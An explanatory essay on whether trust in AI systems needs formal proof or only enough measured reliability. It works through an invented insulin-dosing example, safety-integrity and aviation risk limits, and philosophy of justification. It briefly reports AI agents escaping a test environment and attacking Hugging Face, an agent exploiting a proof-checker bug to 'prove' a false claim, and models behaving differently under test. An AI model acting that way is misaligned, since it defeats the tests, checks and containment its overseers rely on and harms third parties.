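# Does justified trust in an AI system require proof, or only enough probability that it is reliable?

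## What proof, reliability and trust mean, and what is in dispute

Justified trust in an AI system is trust based on good evidence. What counts as good evidence matters in practice whenever people let a system's output replace their own judgement, such as when a doctor acts on a diagnosis from software, a company lets an AI agent run programs on its servers, or a regulator licenses a driverless car. Some of these people want formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by a program, that a model of the system meets a specification in every case the model covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Others accept high enough reliability, which is the probability that the system does what people require of it, per use or per hour, under stated conditions.

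Engineers have long used proofs to check conventional software and chips. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that do so. Proof is poorly suited to neural networks because nobody writes their rules by hand, and what they have to get right, such as a diagnosis, often has no exact definition.

In an invented example, a hospital is considering an AI model that recommends insulin doses based on a patient's blood sugar, weight, recent meals and past doses. Too much insulin can push blood sugar low enough to kill, while too little leaves it high, which usually causes harm more slowly. A short conventional program between the model and the insulin pump enforces a ceiling of 10 units (all numbers in this example are illustrative). It passes on any recommendation of 10 units or fewer, and sends 10 if the model recommends more. The hospital must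 decide whether to rely on the resulting doses.

### Relying on a system and trusting it

Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", where relying on a thing means expecting it to go on performing as it should. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the candidates for this factor: the goodwill of the person trusted, a commitment, or a readiness to take responsibility. A friend who gives away a secret betrays a trust, whereas a car that will not start only disappoints its owner. Software has no goodwill, so on most of these accounts people can rely on it but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. One account that does extend to machines reduces trust to a calculation of how likely the other party is to perform, but its critics object that this describes only reliance.

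Part of what separates trust from reliance may lie with the people behind the machine. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users' trust concerns both the assistant and its developer, and that the developer's interests matter as well as its competence. The hospital can rely on the dosing model, but it has to trust the vendor to disclose any faults its engineers find.

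"Justified" is ambiguous too. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that fits the evidence a person has from trust in someone who really is trustworthy. Trust can fit the evidence for years even though the person trusted is not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than two decades without any medical qualification, and whose patients presumably had ordinary reasons to believe she was competent. Manzini and colleagues use the evidence-based sense because people have only evidence to go on when they decide whether to trust. The argument over proof and probability is mostly about that sense of "justified", and mostly about reliance, even where the participants write "trust".

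Neither "proof" nor "reliability" refers to a feeling of confidence. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, describes formal proofs as no more comprehensible to non-experts than the AI system itself, so a proof might justify relying on a system without reassuring them. Conversely, Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can make up for a system's low reliability in users' eyes.

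A justification for trust can also lapse when the facts it was based on change. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it gives no reason to submit the new one. Similarly, an insulin dose that was right for an eight o'clock glucose reading may be wrong at nine, after breakfast.

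### "For every input" and "how often"

Verification researchers write the claim they want to prove as

$$E, M \models P$$

which Wing explains as follows: a system $M$, working in an environment $E$, satisfies a property $P$. The property is normally universal, something that holds for every input or every possible run. For the hospital's ceiling program it might be "whatever the model recommends, the output is never above 10 units". The proof needs two cases. If the recommendation is 10 or less, the output equals the recommendation, so it is at most 10. If the recommendation is more than 10, the output is 10. That covers every number the model could ever produce, and nobody had to try a single one.

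Testing cannot reach such a conclusion, except where the list of tests covers every possible case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program $P$ as

$$\forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

or in words: for every input $x$ and every number of steps $s$, running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps produces no violation. One bad input refutes the statement. A thousand good ones leave it open. Their example is the breach of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment. The agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

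A reliability figure answers a different question, how often the system fails, and the answer depends on the conditions of use, meaning the range and frequency of the inputs that the system meets in service (engineers call this the operational profile). Suppose the dosing model gets one dose in 10,000 badly wrong for adults, and one in 10 for children, whose records were scarce in its training data. On an adult ward that gives 200 doses a day, that is one bad dose every 50 days. Now let children receive one dose in 20. The overall failure rate becomes

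$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0051$$

or about one dose in 196, which is roughly one a day. Nobody changed the model. The hospital changed its patients. The theorem about the ceiling, meanwhile, is as true on one ward as on the other.

The system can have either kind of support without the other. If the AI model were replaced with a broken one that recommends 10 units to everybody, the proof about the ceiling would still hold, but most patients would get the wrong dose. If instead the good model were kept, restricted to adults and used without the ceiling, it would be right 9,999 times in 10,000. But it may well recommend 80 units for some input, such as a body weight with a misplaced decimal point. If it does, no proof that it never exceeds 10 units is possible.

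The two claims are harder to separate for a learned model. Wing points out that nobody wants a property to hold for all possible data, since a model is only meant to work on the kind of data the world produces. Wing therefore replaces the environment $E$ with an explicit description of the data, $D$, and asks how anyone can trust the specification of $D$, which has to cover cases no one has seen yet. A proof that relies on $D$ needs much the same assumption about the conditions of use as a reliability figure does.

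### Why a proof is not certainty

A valid proof can concern the wrong property. For example, a program may be proven never to give a dose above ten units. That limit may be sensible for most adults, but ten units may be dangerous for a toddler, so the program could harm a toddler even though the proof is correct.

A proof can also rest on the wrong model of the system. The hospital's proof treats the program's output as a number of insulin units. If the pump instead reads that number as tenths of a millilitre, and the insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, an output of 10 delivers 100 units instead of 10, even though every step of the proof is valid.

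The trusted base is everything that must be right before a proof applies to the real system. Kang and Kim divide it into four conditions. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical description must match the system in service. The proof establishes none of these. Even the checker can fail. Version 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three faults that AI-driven testing had found, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to produce working "proofs" of a false statement. A bug of that kind is unlikely to affect a two-case argument about a ceiling, for which the toddler and the pump are much likelier sources of error.

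A proof can also be about probabilities. If two safety checks are independent and each misses at most one dangerous dose in 1,000, it follows mathematically that both miss the same dose at most once in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning for redundant components such as a car's separate sensors. The deduction is valid, but whether the checks are independent and miss that rarely is an empirical question. Two checks that read the same faulty blood-sugar sensor, for example, would fail together.

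So proofs can include probabilities, and both kinds of claim depend on assumptions. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting of US National Science Foundation grantees and others, lists weaknesses of both kinds of guarantee. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs, break easily when that distribution shifts, and may miss rare events. A proof removes doubt about the reasoning that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion. That helps a lot when the reasoning is long and the assumptions are few and easy to check, but rather less when the reasoning is short and the assumptions are many and hard to check.

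### Who holds what

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro make the strongest demand for proof, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They are concerned with AI at or above human level, which malicious people might direct or which might itself be hostile. Such an opponent can manufacture evidence and will search for the one input that makes a system fail, so they conclude that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof". They propose that drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips should not operate without a proof. But their list of research problems includes proving that the probabilities of undesirable outcomes are below set limits, so demanding proof does not always mean demanding zero risk.

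They also expect that most of the powerful systems in use will not be neural networks. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using networks to discover algorithms and then having AI write those algorithms as verified code. When people supplied only the specification, AI tools produced code with a valid proof in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. Under this proposal, the hospital would use a network to work out a dosing rule, then replace the network with a verified program that follows the rule.

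Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, asks for much less. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time, even if nobody can follow how it works. Durán calls this view computational reliabilism. Under it, formal methods are one sign of reliability among several, alongside expert competence and scientific scrutiny. "Most of the time" is too low a standard for insulin dosing, but the view allows a hospital to set a higher one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes an engineering counterpart, statistical certification, in which an assessor samples a network's behaviour and calculates, with stated confidence, whether its risk falls below a fixed threshold.

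Dalrymple and colleagues take a position between these views. They want a quantitative guarantee for high-risk systems and regard tests alone as insufficient, but the guarantee need not be a proof of perfect behaviour. It requires a specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings) and a verifier that connects them. The verifier may produce a proof that the system always complies with the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. They treat full proof as the special case in which the bound is zero relative to the world model. They also account for doubt about the world model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, confidence in a policy proved safe within it should be at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.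 With $\epsilon$ at one in 1,000 and 100 steps, this lower bound is only about 90%.

Tegmark, Omohundro and Wing are among that paper's seventeen authors, so the camps overlap. Much of the disagreement is about where failures come from. Patients don't search for the blood-sugar reading that will fool the dosing model, so a measured failure rate is informative for them if their ward resembles the one where it was measured. An attacker on the hospital's network does search for such a reading, and the failure rate on random inputs is little guide to what the attacker will find. The rest of the disagreement is about which assumptions people can check. The hospital needs only an afternoon to check a 10-unit dose ceiling, but it has no comparable way to check a mathematical description of human metabolism.

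The hospital first has to set the required reliability, the lowest reliability at which relying on the system is warranted, given what patients gain if it works and lose if it fails. It then has to settle what kind of evidence could show that the system reaches that level, and in particular whether a high probability can ever be enough. Next it gathers the evidence. Tests give failure rates, provided the model does not behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. Proofs can cover the ceiling program, and perhaps some properties of the network and each dose as the model proposes it. The hospital then combines the results into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for this use. It deploys the system only after that, and it keeps checking because next year's patients, sensors and software may differ from those the evidence covered.

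## How reliable is reliable enough

The required reliability depends on the stakes. Suppose that relying on a system gains an amount $G$ when the system works and loses an amount $L$ when it fails, both measured against not relying on it. If the system works with probability $p$, the expected result of relying on it is $pG - (1-p)L$, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the gain when the system works equals the loss when it fails, the system only has to work more than half the time. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it has to work more than 99 times in 100.

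In the insulin example, suppose first that the hospital's alternative is a specialist who calculates every dose correctly. Using the model instead saves staff time worth 1 unit per dose, while a badly wrong dose does harm worth 10,000 units (all numbers in the example are illustrative). The hospital saves the time even when the dose is wrong, so $G$ is 1, $L$ is 9,999, and the required reliability is 0.9999. A model that gets one adult dose in 10,000 badly wrong only breaks even, because the time saved over 10,000 doses is worth as much as the harm from the one bad dose. On the ward where one dose in 20 goes to a child, the failure rate was about one in 196, so the hospital would lose about 50 units per dose on average.

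The $p$ in the formula is the probability for the use at hand, given what the person relying on the system knows. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero describe an image classifier with a good track record that labels a photograph of a Siberian husky as a wolf. A dog trainer rejects that label but still considers the classifier trustworthy overall. A nurse who notices that a patient's record lists a weight of 700 kilograms should likewise reject the recommended dose, however reliable the model is on average.

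### When the alternative also makes mistakes

All hospital specialists make mistakes. Suppose that nurses work out the doses and get one in 1,000 badly wrong. Without the model, each dose now carries 10 units of expected harm plus the 1 unit of staff time. Compared with that, a correct dose from the model is 11 units better and a bad one is 9,989 units worse. The required reliability falls to 0.9989, so the model may fail once in about 900 doses instead of once in 10,000.

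This assumes that the nurses' mistakes and the model's do equal harm. Nurses may mostly be wrong by a unit or two, whereas the model may be wrong by ten. If the model's bad doses did ten times as much harm as the nurses', it could fail only once in about 9,000 doses. The hospital should also compare the model with the best alternative it could have, which may be better than its current practice. If having a second nurse check every dose took another unit of time and cut errors to one in 10,000, the required reliability would rise back to 0.9997.

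European transport regulators make a similar comparison under the GAMAB principle, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers have no agreed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, competitors' models and their own previous model. If the baseline changes with each version, risk can grow unnoticed. For example, if the hospital accepted each new version of the dosing model that was no more than 20% worse than the last, the error rate could double in four versions.

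### What scale changes

A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. The leading AI systems have enough users for this to matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts their weekly users at 700 million or more.

If losses simply add up, wider use does not change the threshold, because gains and losses grow in proportion. The threshold rises when many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread out. Nurses can usually rescue one patient whose blood sugar has crashed. If a faulty update overdoses every patient on the ward within the same hour, there are too few nurses to treat them all, and some patients die who would have survived if the overdoses had been spread out. People rarely all make the same mistake at once, but copies of a model can, because they share the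 same faults.

Scale also matters to anyone who has to limit the total harm. If one dose in 10,000 is bad, a hospital giving 200 doses a day will give about seven bad doses a year, and 1,000 such hospitals will give about 7,300. A health ministry that will accept no more than 730 has to require a failure rate of one in 100,000, even if each hospital would accept a higher one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set such limits with a "societal risk curve", which gives the acceptable yearly frequency of harmful events of each size.

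### Irreversible and catastrophic losses

As the loss grows, the required reliability approaches 1. With a gain of 1 and a loss of a billion, a system may fail at most about once in a billion uses. The threshold reaches 1 only if the loss is infinite. Treating human extinction, or even a single death, as an infinite loss makes the calculation useless, because it would rule out any system with a nonzero chance of failure. That includes formally verified systems, since there is always some small probability that the trusted base contains an error.

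Doing without AI also carries risks. Nurses occasionally kill patients, and a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped might destroy a world that gave it up. If every option has some chance of an infinite loss, every option has an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value cannot rank them. A failure rate of one in ten would be no worse than one in a trillion, and nobody would have a reason to reduce the failure rate. It makes more sense to treat the loss as finite but very large.

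The risk of an irreversible loss also grows with repeated exposure. If a system has a probability $q$ of causing a permanent loss at each exposure, and the exposures are independent, the chance of avoiding a loss over $n$ exposures is $(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at one in 1,000 and one exposure a day, the chance of avoiding a loss for a year is about 69%. To keep the yearly risk below one in a million, the daily risk has to stay below about one in 365 million.

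*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in all respects. It calls the probability that such a system escapes human control the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton supposedly estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and supported the 1945 test because the chance was low enough. The paper gives his estimate as less than 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. A press article preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* cites a 1959 interview with Compton and gives slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is about 90 times the second. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, they correspond to expected losses of up to 69,000 lives and about 770 lives.

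### Whether stakes bear on belief or only on action

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner asked about the same episode, wondering what probability of no runaway reaction the bomb's designers had required. He argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to judge when it is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

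Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single verdict on whether it is safe suits both uses. He argued that scientists should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each user weigh it against their own stakes. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey's defenders answer that a person can have a degree of confidence without accepting any hypothesis about it.

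In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas describes a more practical difficulty. In studies of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which showed tumours. Before anyone calculates a probability, whoever classifies a borderline slide has to decide whether it would be worse to miss a tumour or to report one that isn't there.

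The hospital would face the same difficulty. Suppose the vendor tests 100,000 adult doses and finds 6 that are clearly dangerous and 14 that are borderline. The measured reliability is 0.99994 if only the clear cases count as failures, but 0.9998 if the borderline cases count too, which is below the threshold of 0.9999. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, because the vendor cannot know the stakes on every ward. But the vendor has to report how it classified the borderline doses along with the probability, or the hospital will adopt the vendor's judgement of the stakes without knowing it.

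Some philosophers go further and argue that stakes affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley describes a woman who plans to deposit her pay on a Friday, sees a long queue at the bank and considers coming back the next day. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. It seems right to say that she knows the bank will be open if the deposit is not urgent, but wrong if a bill is due soon and her account is nearly empty, even though she has the same evidence in both cases.

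Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for the view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). In their example, a traveller in Boston hears from a stranger that a train stops at Foxboro. A traveller who hardly cares whether it does can take the stranger's word for it, but one whose career depends on getting to Foxboro ought to check. Fantl and McGrath hold that anyone who is justified in believing something may act as if it were true. The traveller whose career is at stake may not simply board the train, and so is not justified in believing that it stops at Foxboro.

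Critics reject that principle. Jessica Brown (2008) gives the example of a surgeon who knows which of a patient's kidneys is diseased but should still check the records before operating. On this account, the stakes affect only what the surgeon should do. Pragmatic encroachment also oddly implies that the worried traveller could come to know that the train stops at Foxboro by ceasing to care about the job, without learning anything more about the train.

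Defenders of encroachment and their critics would both tell the hospital to demand better evidence when a mistake would do more harm, so the hospital can decide without settling their dispute. They disagree about how to describe a doctor whose evidence falls short of the threshold. Defenders would say that the doctor is not justified in believing that the dose is correct. Critics could say that the doctor is justified in believing it but not in relying on that belief.

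### The figures engineers use

Engineers have been setting required reliabilities for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives the range of failure probabilities for each:

| Level | Failures per demand, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often |
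|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | one in 10 to one in 100 | one in 100,000 to one in a million |
| 2 | one in 100 to one in 1,000 | one in a million to one in 10 million |
| 3 | one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | one in 10 million to one in 100 million |
| 4 (highest) | one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 | one in 100 million to one in a billion |

The required level depends on how much the system has to reduce the risk. Suppose a chemical reactor would explode once in ten years without protection, and its owners will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years, so they need to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. If a shutdown system has to provide that whole reduction, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is level 3. If an independent relief valve already cuts the risk tenfold, the shutdown system may fail once in 200 demands, which is level 2. The hospital's ceiling program handles 200 doses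 a day, so the hourly figures would apply to it.

Aviation regulators decide how often a failure may occur by how severe it would be. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical distress and possibly injuries may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, and about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and normally destroys the aircraft.

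The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record. According to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about 10% of those accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which set a limit of one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft was then assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one is allowed a hundredth of the total, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

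This reasoning does not weigh gains against losses, and its result is much stricter than the threshold formula would require. Suppose an aircraft carries 150 people, each life is worth \$10 million, and each hour of flight is worth \$100 to each passenger. The loss is then 100,000 times the gain, so the formula would permit a crash every 100,000 hours. The limit for all systems together is 100 times stricter. The formula gives the point at which flying becomes better than staying at home, but if manufacturers can make aircraft much safer at a reasonable cost, passengers can fairly expect them to do so.

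Many industries make that expectation explicit by setting two limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In the usual form of this scheme, operators whose risk falls between the limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

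According to the FAA, meeting numerical safety targets provides some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it recommends a disciplined development process, with more rigour where failures would be more severe. One reason for such additional requirements is that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes so many tests.

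### Numbers proposed for advanced AI

Such numbers are still rare for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Koessler and colleagues propose limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage, but they don't specify the number of points or the amount of damage. Other industries offer little help, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across countries and industries. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

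Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a one-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

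That multiple implies a current risk of about one in 1,000. The same article reports much higher estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A 10% risk would be 10 million to 100 million times Russell's limits. The comparison is rough because catastrophic harm need not mean extinction and the executives' estimates are not for a single year.

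Russell's limit is a judgement, and arguably a lenient one. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, even without counting future generations. Lowering the acceptable probability in proportion would give a limit of about one in 8 trillion per year, but Russell's is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. However, advanced AI might bring far greater benefits than a nuclear plant, which would justify accepting more risk. Neither adjustment would permit a risk anywhere near one in ten. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

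The main objection to adopting a numerical limit on risk now is that the risk is difficult to estimate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail and assign a probability to each. General-purpose AI has too many uses for that, and the outcome also depends on attackers, targets and defences. Developers therefore mostly set limits on a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now, because capabilities are easier to measure, but they want risk estimates to help determine those limits. Otherwise a company may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from, say, cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

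### Who may set the limit

The threshold formula assumes that the same party receives the gain and bears the loss. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company \$1 billion, and that a failure would do \$1 trillion of damage. If the company is worth \$100 billion, it can lose no more than that. The company would then calculate that the model needs a reliability of only about 0.99, but the figure would be about 0.999 if the company bore all the damage. A company acting purely in its own interest would therefore accept a probability of failure about ten times too high.

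This is a large part of the case for taking the decision away from developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell accuses them of gambling with humanity's future, and he told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot be left to set the limits alone, and cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set them. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally decide the criteria through collective deliberation, and developers should have to show that their systems meet them.

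Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate body to set limits, but they want companies to start experimenting with their own. Companies already accept some level of risk with every release, whether or not anyone states it. They also know more about their models than regulators do, although governments know more about likely attackers and society's weak points. But a company that has to meet a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low risk estimates, so regulators may have to make their own.

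Government limits have problems too. A company's revenue leaves out much of the benefit of AI, such as scientific discoveries that others build on. A regulator who is blamed for accidents but not for missed cures may also set too strict a limit. Harm can cross borders, so a limit set in Washington would expose people in Nairobi to risk even though they have no vote there. Even a limit that is right for society as a whole can be unfair to the few people who bear most of the risk. Many regulators therefore also cap the risk to any one person, commonly at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

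The same conflict exists on the hospital ward, where the hospital gains staff time and the patients suffer the bad doses. Nurses make ten serious mistakes in 10,000 doses. A required reliability of 0.9989 would allow the model eleven, and only the time saved would justify the extra one. Patients could reasonably object unless the nurses spend that time on their care. After consulting patients' representatives, the hospital sets the required reliability at 0.9999 per dose, which allows a tenth as many serious mistakes as the nurses make now.

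## Whether a high probability is enough to justify reliance

Suppose the hospital had good evidence that the dosing model meets the required reliability of 0.9999, but nobody there or at the vendor could follow how the network turns a patient's record into a number of units. A doctor who sees a recommendation of 6 units would know only that the model is very rarely wrong. Some philosophers think this can be enough to justify believing the dose is right.

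Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees that a door is closed is justified in believing it even if they don't know how vision works. A lucky guess is not justified even when it is true, because guesses are usually wrong.

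In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) extended the theory to computer simulations. A large simulation goes through more steps than anyone could check. If people had to check every step before believing the result, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Under computational reliabilism, the computation only has to be reliable. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this standard to an imaginary "dose-AI" that calculates chemotherapy doses.

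Goldman's theory does not require the believer to have any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect researchers to give reasons for thinking it is reliable, and those reasons must come from methods that are themselves reliable. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. The hospital needs such reasons too, since it cannot choose a model for its reliability without evidence that the model is reliable.

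### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence and consider verification and validation the strongest. "Verification" here means any check that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, including but not limited to formal verification. Validation compares the program's results with the world. Engineers could verify that the dosing software converts units properly, which rules out one way for a dose to be wrong. They could validate its doses against patients' blood sugar a few hours later, which shows whether earlier doses were right.

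Robustness analysis compares models built on different assumptions. If they agree, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of movements between populations. They agreed closely on when infections would peak, but the share of people infected was 5–10% higher in the second because it assumed that people mix evenly. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing more than the predicted size. Agreement also counts for less when models share a weakness. For example, three dosing models trained on the same records, which include too few children, could all be unreliable for children even if they agree.

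A technique's track record gives some reason to expect it to work again, provided conditions have not changed. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, which followed a different trajectory. On Ariane 5's first flight in 1996, its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

The fourth source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a model's assumptions and recognise implausible results. A diabetes specialist, for example, would notice if a system recommended 40 units of insulin for a small adult. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It carries more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

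For machine learning, Durán groups the indicators under technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by the relevant community. One of his cases shows why performance is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It would rank a criminal's photograph above a non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the faces. Durán argues that these results do not justify calling a stranger a criminal, because the network was not based on any knowledge of law, psychology or the causes of crime.

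A reliabilist can deny that we are justified in relying on a network that usually identifies criminals correctly in one collection of photographs, because success on that collection is not the same as a general tendency to succeed. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly while the criminals frowned. A network that relied on expressions would misclassify criminals who smiled. Background knowledge is evidence of reliability because it helps people judge whether past success will carry over to new cases.

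The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that the kind of error matters as well as the number. He imagines Roger, who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, people would doubt that Roger knows what a cube is. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) apply the point to an oncologist who is right 950 times in 1,000 and an AI system that is right 990 times. They argue that the system's judgement is not necessarily better justified, because its errors may be much stranger.

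Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification of the reused module, for example, would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5. A simpler reply is to weigh errors by the harm they do. The AI system makes a fifth as many errors as the oncologist, so it is the better choice unless its average error does more than five times as much harm as the oncologist's, though strange errors make that average hard to estimate in advance.

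### Which process produced the output

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, pointed out that every belief comes from many types of process at once. Suppose the dosing model recommends 3 units for a nine-year-old on the mixed ward. Relying on that dose means using the model on that ward, where it goes badly wrong about once in 196 doses, and also using it on a child, where it goes badly wrong once in ten. Reliabilists have to say which figure determines whether the doctor's belief is justified.

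James Beebe (2004) proposed using the broadest class of cases that nobody could divide further in a way that changes the error rate. The ward as a whole is not such a class, because the error rate varies with age. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson (2013) replied that someone can always divide the cases into those where the output is true and those where it is false, so every process would count as either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

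The hospital can avoid that result by using only facts that staff can know before they give the dose, such as age, weight and kidney function. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to rely on a dose, since a nurse who knows that the patient is a child should use the figure for children. It may not satisfy philosophers, because different people know different facts. The practical difficulty is that narrow groups have few past cases. A proof that covers every input avoids this difficulty because it also covers every group of patients.

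### Lottery tickets and normic support

A fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner has been drawn, but the organisers have not announced the result. Any given ticket has lost with probability 0.999999, yet its owner does not seem justified in believing outright that it lost. If she then reads a different winning number in a newspaper, she does seem justified, even if newspapers misprint such numbers more often than once in a million, so the less probable belief is better justified.

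Treating a probability of 0.999999 as enough to justify belief also leads to a paradox. In a lottery where each ticket has that probability of losing, someone could justifiably believe of each ticket that it lost. Putting those beliefs together, she would conclude that every ticket lost, which she knows is false.

In *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), the philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different standard, normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would be abnormal for the claim to be false, meaning that its falsehood would need a special explanation. A number misprinted in a newspaper needs such an explanation, perhaps a typing error, but a winning ticket doesn't, because some ticket had to win. Normic support is weaker than proof, since newspapers do make mistakes, but no probability short of certainty guarantees it. It also avoids the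 paradox, because evidence that normically supports each of two claims supports both together.

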